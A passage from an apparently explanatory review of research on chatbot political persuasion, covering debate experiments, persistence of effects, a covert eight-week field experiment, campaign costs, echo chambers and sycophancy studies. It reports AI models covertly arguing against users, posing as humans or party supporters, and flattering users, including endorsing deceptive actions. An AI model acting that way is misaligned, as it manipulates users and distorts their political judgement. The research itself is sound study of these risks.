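| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

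Typing speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also made fewer claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

This result supports the idea that information density matters, though the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. It also suggests that the lead could shrink in spoken conversation, where a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to hear.

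Participants were bad at noticing false claims. How often a persuader's claims were wrong had almost no relationship with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. A campaign using such a model would therefore have little reason to fear that the model's errors would put voters off.

AI also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to act, at least when the stakes were low. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

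### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up, but the fall is too large for that to matter much.

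Shorter follow-ups are more useful for judging effects on an election a few weeks away. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted for more than a month, but this figure measures how much of each person's initial change remained, whatever had caused it. A more direct test compares people who had talked with the pro-Harris model with those who had talked with the pro-Trump model. After more than a month, the difference in candidate preference between the two groups was about a quarter of its original size and no longer statistically significant. The pro-Harris group was still 3.0 percentage points more likely than the pro-Trump group to choose Harris, but the pro-Trump group was no more likely to choose Trump.

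Persuasion probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% of AI's effect remained in the September survey. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

None of these experiments measured opinions a week or two after the conversation, the period that matters most late in a campaign. If the one-month figure is a fair guide, a conversation three weeks before polling day would keep at least 40% of its effect, and one the night before would keep much more. Fading therefore protects voters well against a single conversation a year before an election, but does little to protect them against one in the final days.

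A chatbot can also talk to the same person many times. It isn't known whether each conversation shifts the person's views further or only restores the part of the earlier shift that has faded.

### Why a changed opinion isn't a changed vote

The British studies report their effects in percentage points, but the 12.9 figure is an average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of people who changed sides. The same average shift can come with very different numbers of changed votes. If ten Trump supporters all move from 95 to 91 on the Harris–Trump scale, the average shift is 4 points and nobody changes their vote. The average is also 4 points if nine stay put and one moves from 70 to 30, but then one supporter in ten has changed sides.

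In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy under discussion supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. The experiments measured support for single policies, not for parties or candidates.

Of these studies, Lin's experiments came closest to measuring votes, by asking people how they would vote. The answers suggest that one conversation changed the stated choice of about two in a hundred Americans, which is the better figure to use for a presidential race between famous candidates. But people answered minutes after the conversation, and no rival campaign had replied.

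Lin and colleagues didn't want to influence the election, so they measured only stated intentions and told participants about the persuasion before polling day. Public voting records could show whether participants in a future American study voted, but the ballot is secret, so researchers would still have to rely on participants to report whom they chose.

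## Do these effects appear in ordinary use and in elections?

In the best test so far of everyday use, a chatbot that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks barely changed their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot built for the study. When a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

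Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users argue about politics.

The smaller estimate is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. The true effect is very unlikely to be anywhere near 0.36 SD, but it could be zero or as large as 0.12 SD, about the size of the shift after people switched on X's algorithmic feed.

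### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay participants to read or reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that experiments with this enforced exposure also don't account for whether people consider AI canvassing legitimate. People who consider it illegitimate may never answer the first message.

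The average effect on a group is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average shift among those who do. Everyone in the open conversation received it, but users of the covert chatbot received it only if the policy came up. The average would be 0.034 SD if one user in ten discussed the policy and those users moved by 0.34 SD, or if every user discussed it and moved by 0.034 SD. If the policy became the main issue of a campaign and everybody started asking about it, the effect could grow several times over in the first case, but probably not in the second, where everyone was already discussing it.

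Both steps probably contributed to the small result. A remark inside an answer about grocery prices is likely to be shorter and easier to ignore than a conversation devoted to one policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what it costs a campaign to get people to receive a chatbot's message. In two initial survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. On whether immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition, both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

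The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, using advertisements on Meta's platforms and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They divided the cost of each conversation by 0.05, assuming a conversation would have the same lasting 5-point effect as in the experiment.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
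| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the video advertisement only if they keep 100% of their effect in real life while the advertisement keeps 1%. Chen and colleagues took the 1% figure from a survey of 12 experts, who estimated how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. It was the lowest answer; the median was 14% and the highest was 60%. With the median answer for the advertisement, it would cost only about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots can do.

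In the field experiment, the covert effect was about 9% as large as the effect of the open conversation. This is close to the experts' median estimate, although they were judging YouTube advertisements.

The evidence that chatbots are hard to scale up is stronger. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbot conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

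Newer models are better at persuading the people who talk to them. If the 20.3-point effect that Chen, Kalla and Le found on the same tuition policy faded no faster, it would cut the cost of persuading someone by about a third. A more persuasive model still wouldn't reach the 99% of people who never start a conversation.

Campaigns have these costs, but companies that own popular chatbots, such as OpenAI and xAI, don't have to advertise for conversations because users already come to them with questions. The covert chatbot in the field experiment is therefore a closer test of what such a company could do if it wanted to slant its product.

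### What the field experiment did not test

The covert chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so if it had worked well, it would have drawn supporters and opponents of the policy closer together. A chatbot with the same slant for everyone would instead agree with some users and disagree with others, and one that matched its slant to each user would agree with nearly everyone.

A chatbot that agrees with its users might affect them quite differently. People who already hold a view can't be converted to it, but they can become more certain of it or more eager to vote. They are also less likely to notice a slant they like, as the writing experiments showed. Eight weeks with a chatbot that kept agreeing might therefore affect people more than eight weeks with one that kept objecting, or it might have no effect, and this experiment can't settle which.

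The study also covered only one economic policy. A covert slant might have more effect in an obscure local race, where voters know much less. But the chatbot deliberately argued a case, which most chatbots don't do when someone asks about the economy, so the result is reassuring about milder slants on similar issues.

### How much could a slanted chatbot move an election?

A calculation puts rough limits on the effect. If a chatbot pushes all its users towards the same side, the shift in the whole electorate is the share of voters exposed multiplied by the average shift among them. The share could be 8% or 40%, depending on which survey of election-related use is the better guide, and the field experiment gives shifts of 1 and 21 points. The table shows the resulting shifts in the electorate in percentage points.

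| Share of voters exposed | Average shift of 1 point | Average shift of 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The top figure, 8.4 points, isn't realistic. It requires 40% of voters to have a conversation in which an AI openly tries to persuade them, but many of that 40% may only have asked an AI for practical information, such as when the polls close. It also counts every user as someone the AI could win over. That was true in the experiment, because the AI always argued for the side the user opposed, but many users would already be on the side a company promoted. If half of them were, the shift would be 4.2 points. If 40% of that shift remained after a month, as in some survey experiments, it would be 1.7 points.

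The bottom figure may be too low. The 1-point shift already averages in people who never raised the policy, while the 8% counts only people who asked a chatbot about the elections, so multiplying them adjusts for exposure twice. It makes more sense to multiply the 1-point shift by the share of adults who use chatbots at all, which is about half. That gives 0.5 points, or about 0.25 if half of the users already agree with the chatbot.

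These figures measure changes in opinion about policies, and people can change their minds about one policy and still vote as before. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation changed the stated vote of about two people in a hundred. Replacing the 21 points with 2 gives a change in vote share of 0.16 points if 8% of voters are exposed and 0.8 points if 40% are.

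A covert slant probably has an even smaller effect. If it changes votes about a tenth as much as an open conversation does, and half of adults use the chatbot, it would shift vote share by about 0.1 points. This is a rough guess because it combines results from different experiments. In a state with 3 million voters, about 3,000 people would switch their votes, which would change the margin by 6,000 and matter only in an extremely close race.

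### Did AI persuasion affect the 2026 midterms?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review in December 2025 that it would be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments. Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't translated into real-world persuasion at all. Participants in experiments have volunteered their attention, and their willingness to take part may mean that they don't hold their views very strongly.

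In the midterms, campaigns could test whether these sceptics were right. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters although he is "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds.

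Few people who receive campaign texts have a conversation with the sender. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a vendor reported that 5% to 10% of people replied, and that 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. The vendor has a commercial interest in high figures, but even these mean that at most 2% of recipients had a long exchange. NPR also reported that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded at all. If 1% of recipients have a conversation and each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, texting persuades one recipient in 2,000.

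*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Tadepalli argues that if AI messaging worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

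This is weak evidence about chatbots. A video made with AI is still an advertisement, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without it. The polls would also have already reflected any persuasion that happened before the interviews. There were other reasons to expect polling errors, too. A few days before the election, Dimock (2026) warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* about fake respondents and surveys that use AI-generated answers.

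Chatbots are very unlikely to be the main reason Democrats did better than expected. Someone could cite the same polling error as evidence that they were, since most chatbots lean left. But to explain a four-point error in the margin between the parties, chatbots would have had to move 2% of all voters from Republicans to Democrats, too late for the polls to measure. That is a quarter of the 8% who used chatbots for election information. By comparison, models that were trying to persuade people changed about two votes in a hundred.

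Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and those that attract real supporters may be harder to recognise.

AI persuasion can change what people do as well as how they answer opinion surveys. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people to give real money to charity. But these participants had also agreed to a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would pay attention to one in ordinary use.

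### What could current studies miss?

A small effect might build up over years, although persuasion fades. Suppose a covert slant moved users by 1 point every eight weeks, and 15% of each shift lasted, as in the British follow-up survey. After two years the total would be about 2.8 points, with 1 point from the latest eight weeks and 0.15 from each of the twelve earlier periods. If nothing faded, the total would be 13 points. Frequent repetition might slow the fading and raise the total above 2.8.

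Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests another reason why people might gradually adopt an AI's biases. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either a person or an AI. A language model wrote all the replies. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more.

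This may not apply to politics. Chen and colleagues also varied whether their chatbot identified itself as a human or an AI, and found no difference in how much it changed views on immigration, either immediately or five weeks later. People may care enough about immigration to argue with anyone, or they may have doubted the chatbot's claim to be human.

AI also reaches voters through search engines. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), from the political technology investor Higher Ground Labs, describes new polling on how voters planned to learn about candidates. 15% planned to use a chatbot, while 62% planned to use Google search, where AI summaries now appear above the results. The company calls the 15% a decisive slice of the electorate in close races, but this confuses the people who use a chatbot with the people whose votes it changes.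 If one chatbot user in fifty switched sides, only 0.3% of all votes would change.

The 62% may matter more, because search users don't have to choose to talk to an AI, which largely removes the problem that made the campaign texts fail. The field experiment didn't test this kind of exposure. Voters could still be reluctant to accept what the AI tells them, since in the same polling about a third trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and another third trusted neither.

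An effect large enough to decide a very close race could be far too small for any of these studies to detect. If researchers simply compared the votes of people who had used a slanted chatbot with those of people who had used a neutral one, they would need about 2 million people in each group for a difference of 0.1 percentage points to be as large as its margin of error. Adjusting for how people voted before would reduce that number, but it would still be many times larger than 3,160. Only the companies that run the chatbots have that many users, and the experiment itself would risk changing the result of an election.

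## Do chatbots create echo chambers or draw people towards the centre?

Chatbots can do either, depending mainly on whether they agree with people or challenge them. When researchers tell a chatbot to agree, people's views sometimes become slightly more extreme. When they tell it to disagree, people tend to become more moderate or less certain. There is less evidence about chatbots without such instructions, and most of it shows little change in how far apart people's views are.

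*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example of how a chatbot might act as an echo chamber. If someone asks whether films are getting longer or they're just imagining it, the chatbot will probably agree that films are getting longer, and it will probably also agree with someone who asks whether they're getting shorter. Both people may end up more confident, although they can't both be right.

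### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people search differently with a chatbot than with a search engine. They asked 115 Americans to research universal healthcare, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

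The researchers labelled each query as favouring the person's existing view, opposing it or neither, then subtracted the share that opposed it from the share that favoured it. Someone who made three favourable queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average score was 1.5% for ordinary search and 15% to 16% for chat, whether or not the chat system linked to sources. People made about three and a half queries each in the chat systems, so a score of 15% means that they made, on average, about half a query more in favour of their view than against it.

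In a second experiment, another 148 people used chat systems that secretly favoured or opposed their view. Sharma and colleagues compared them with the chat users from the first experiment. The table combines both experiments. Attitude change is measured on a six-point scale, and positive numbers mean people moved further in the direction they already leaned.

| System | Tilt of queries | Attitude change | Tilt of essays |
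|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.5% | 0.03 | 35% |
| Neutral chat | 15.6% | 0.00 | 35% |
| Chat that agreed | 42.9% | 0.27 | 52% |
| Chat that disagreed | 12.3% | 0.08 | 16% |

The agreeing system had by far the largest effect on what people asked. This could be a feedback loop, in which a one-sided answer raises points that people then ask more about. The agreeing system's effect on attitudes was small, and the difference from the neutral system narrowly missed statistical significance. People didn't rate the agreeing system as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

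Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more opinions to a chatbot because they write to it somewhat as they would to a person. One participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" in a query. But search engines also let people favour their own side, because they choose which links to open. Search engine users clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Chatbot users may have done some of this selection through their questions instead, which would explain why the essays were equally one-sided.

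One result from the first experiment suggests that even neutral chat might polarise people. Afterwards, participants read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chat users agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for users of ordinary search. This result is hard to reconcile with their unchanged attitudes, and the experiment needs repeating because it had only about 40 people in each group.

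Nobody seems to have repeated it directly, but two later experiments are relevant. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events. Those who used chat searched more narrowly than those who used filters, and made an average of 1.17 queries for things that weren't in the catalogue, compared with 0.60. This supports the idea that chat lets people's assumptions steer a search, although the searches weren't political.

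The other experiment did concern politics, and it found that chat and search had nearly the same effect on people's views. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British residents to research issues such as immigration and climate change with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups became slightly more progressive on the issues they researched. The researchers also looked for a rise in extremism, but they counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who moved from agreeing to strongly agreeing wouldn't count, so the test could easily have missed an echo chamber.

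### What happens when a chatbot agrees?

The most direct evidence for echo chambers comes from three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, another questioned them, and a third had no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models.

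In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The changes were small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity, which limits how well the experiment's results apply to everyday use. *AI Pandering* found that real chatbots do often move towards the user's view during a conversation, but how far they move varies a lot between models and topics.

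The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Some chatbots gave facts while agreeing or disagreeing with people, and others validated people or disagreed with them without giving facts. The agreeable chatbot produced more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one only when both gave facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided selection of facts caused the polarisation. A chatbot trained not to flatter people could therefore still polarise them if it kept choosing facts that supported their views.

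Luettgau and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They gave some of the 1,711 people in a second study a version of GPT-4o that supported whatever they already believed, and found that it affected their beliefs no differently from ordinary GPT-4o. But their main measure was the average change in belief in true and false statements, so if the chatbot strengthened true beliefs in some people and false beliefs in others, those changes could largely cancel out. Rathje and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how extreme each person's attitude was.

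Rathje and colleagues also found that participants preferred the agreeable chatbots, chose them when they could, and saw them as unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Chatbots often agree with users outside politics too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to take responsibility in personal disputes.

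### Do Republicans and Democrats use different chatbots?

Echo chambers could also form if people chose chatbots that matched their politics, much as many Americans choose cable news channels. So far, American voters show little sign of doing this. In EMI Research Solutions' market-research survey *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and the most popular products ranked in the same order across political groups. The company's *The Right Tool for the Right Job* found similarly modest differences in what people used ChatGPT for, with 29% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats preferring it for research.

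Republicans are therefore not avoiding a product whose models tend to lean left. Grok doesn't look like a Republican equivalent either. Only 8% of American adults ever use it, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Pew doesn't break its figures down by party, but even if every Grok user were a Republican, many more Republicans would use ChatGPT than Grok.

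Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but the gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

People could still come to choose their chatbots along party lines. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes chatbots that have appeared on conservative social media sites, though it found their performance uneven. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same views of AI companies in 2024 but have since moved far apart. Political professionals may already be choosing by party. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, based on a survey of campaigns, describes Claude as the Democrats' tool. But campaign staff aren't typical voters, and disliking a company doesn't always stop people from using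 its products.

### The Financial Times analysis

John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, makes the best-known case that chatbots moderate opinion. It compares the answers of four companies' chatbots with the views of ordinary Americans. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large election survey with simulated users, half of them without any background information.

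Grok's answers pulled towards the centre-right, while those of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. This could push people near the middle slightly to one side. But the answers were on average less extreme than the positions of hardliners on both sides, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines are linked to autism.

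The analysis measured answers and not changes in people. The users were themselves language models, and a formula supplied the "nudge". According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's position after the conversation as:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose positions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, the chatbot answers everybody at −2, and people always move a fifth of the way towards the answer they receive. A user at −9 moves to −7.6 and a user at 9 moves to 6.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. The assumption about how people move guarantees this result.

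That assumption matters most when a chatbot agrees with people. If it gives the first user an answer at −7 and the second an answer at 7, both still move towards the centre under the formula, to −8.6 and 8.6, even though each has just heard arguments for their own side. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people in this situation moved further from the centre.

Rosen-Birch adds that the 20% figure has no basis in the study Burn-Murdoch cites for it, which tested models that were told to persuade. This seems right, but the complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy seems wrong, since his analysis included chatbots that knew the user's leanings. The analysis's finding about chatbots' answers is useful, and it can be true even though chatbots also adapt to their users, because an answer can move towards a hardliner's view and still be milder than that view.

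### Experiments with people

Chatbots can moderate real people's opinions when they are set up to do so. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a study from the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine. They answered on a seven-point scale, from stopping all support to doing whatever it took to help Ukraine win. Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that tried either to move them to the midpoint or to leave their opinions unchanged.

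Most people didn't change their answer, but on average the first group ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the second, and some of the effect remained a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. It didn't change in the control group, even though Walter had told that chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident. This is a small piece of evidence that agreement doesn't always polarise people.

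In a second experiment, on immigration, people talked to the chatbot, talked to a participant from the opposite side who could earn a dollar by persuading them, or read a list of the same arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had. All three groups moved towards the midpoint, and the differences between them weren't significant. The list had the largest estimated effect, so the arguments may have mattered more than the conversation.

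This experiment had no untreated group, so the size of the effects is uncertain. People who start at either end of a scale can only move inwards, so some will look more moderate the second time just because they answered a little differently. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three methods. The chatbot's main advantage was that people enjoyed it more, and a company could offer it to far more people than human persuaders could reach.

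Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans for *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*. Chatbots argued against participants' most polarised views, and those views became less extreme. The study used an unrelated conversation as a control.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, or talked about something non-political. Among 1,968 participants, attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect. *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, seems to describe the same experiment and puts the fall in confidence at about four percentage points.

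These results match those of Rathje and colleagues for chatbots that challenge people's views, but not for chatbots that agree with them. Perhaps many participants were already too sure of their views to become much surer. Or GPT-4, an older model, may have been worse at finding supporting facts that people hadn't heard. On present evidence, chatbots seem better at making people doubt their views than at making them more certain.

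### Discussion without a goal

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied something closer to an ordinary political conversation. They encouraged Americans to treat a chatbot as a discussion partner, without telling the model to persuade anyone. The study used six leading models and had 4,088 participants, a quarter of whom talked about travel as a control. It covered 65 proposals, on subjects from taxes and climate policy to the design of chatbots.

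The researchers compared the results with those of deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The organisers ask for participants' views before and after.

On average, the AI conversations shifted opinions in similar directions to the deliberative polls, but they didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the two parties' average opinions by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change.

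Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they didn't test this. The chatbot conversations lasted ten minutes on average, while the deliberative polls involved much more and took place in earlier years with different people. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison of party gaps in advance. These limitations weaken the evidence that talking to people works better than talking to AI, but they matter less for the finding that a short chat doesn't narrow the gap.

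The overall spread of opinion, measured by standard deviation, rose slightly after the AI conversations, by about 0.1 points, but fell in the deliberative polls. The increase wasn't significantly larger than in the control group, so the conversations may not have caused it. The spread can grow even if the gap between the party averages stays the same. For example, if two Democrats move from 6 and 8 to 5 and 9, and two Republicans move from 2 and 4 to 1 and 5, the party averages remain 7 and 3, but opinions are more spread out.

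### How the findings fit together

Most of the evidence for moderation comes from chatbots that researchers had instructed to challenge people. People may not choose such a chatbot for themselves. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the validating one, and Rathje's participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them. A company that wants users to come back therefore has a reason to offer a validating chatbot, which is more likely to polarise them.

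Who chooses the topic also matters. In most of these experiments, researchers decided what people would discuss and often gave the chatbot arguments to use. In everyday use, people decide whether to talk about politics at all, and Sharma's experiments suggest that they then ask questions that favour their own side. Accurate answers to such questions can still leave someone with a one-sided picture. Users' choice of topic can also limit a chatbot's influence. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot could argue only when its users raised the policy.

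"Polarisation" also means different things in these studies. In Walter's first experiment, people moved towards the centre and said they better understood those who disagreed with them, but felt no warmer towards them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found almost the reverse. In their study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue the participant had chosen.

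A chatbot from the other party that agreed with participants reduced the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 5.3 points, compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because participants liked their own party less. Participants' positions on the issue didn't change, and the effects on warmth had disappeared a month later. Agreement can therefore reduce hostility when it comes from the other party, even though it may make views more extreme when it comes from an ordinary chatbot.

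How a chatbot disagrees can also affect hostility. Hruschka and Appel found that people felt warmer towards their opponents when the chatbot acknowledged other views and asked questions than when it argued bluntly. Measuring only policy positions would have missed most of this difference.

Chatbots probably do little at present to polarise or moderate the typical user's opinions. In experiments, they moderated opinions only when given an unusual goal and polarised them only when unusually agreeable, while ordinary discussion left the party gap almost unchanged. People who often discuss politics with a chatbot that knows and shares their views could be an exception. The experiments can't show what happens to them, because participants were recruited online and chatted for only a few minutes.

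### Would a shared pull to the centre make everyone think alike?

Some people might welcome a pull to the centre, but it could reduce the variety of opinion in a society if the few models that millions of people consult all favour similar positions. That variety matters because majorities are sometimes wrong. Votes for women were once a fringe cause, and a chatbot that nudged everyone towards the moderate opinion of the time would have made it harder for the cause to spread.

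The position of the centre depends on who designs the scale, as it does in political quizzes. The midpoint in Walter's first experiment was current policy, so a chatbot that moved people towards it was also persuading them to accept that policy. Walter acknowledges that people who think polarisation is bad may disagree about where the middle should be.

Convergence is easier to defend on questions of fact. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as search engines did. Shared facts would also give citizens some of the common ground that Sunstein feared they would lose.

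DeliberationBench provides some evidence that different models influence people in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the effects of the six models, which included GPT-5, DeepSeek and Grok 4. But participants were split across 12 topics and a control group, so only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, and the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

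A uniform slant can move the average opinion and leave people just as far apart. For opinion to become more uniform, people at the extremes have to move inwards by more than others move outwards. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, opinions would converge quickly if each conversation moved everyone a fifth of the way towards the same answer. After ten conversations, only about 11% of the original distance between any two users would be left. In DeliberationBench, the spread of opinion didn't narrow at all after one conversation.

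Chatbots might make people's reasons more alike before they make their positions more alike. The writing sessions Bhat and colleagues studied suggest that an AI can influence which topics people bring up. Two voters could disagree about immigration as strongly as before but both discuss only its effect on wages, because their chatbots raised that subject. A survey that asks for their position on a seven-point scale wouldn't detect the change.

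## What reduces political slant or its influence?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their chatbots shouldn't favour any political side, and both have published tests of how well the chatbots meet that standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral user asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly liberal user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the strongly conservative user complains of an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

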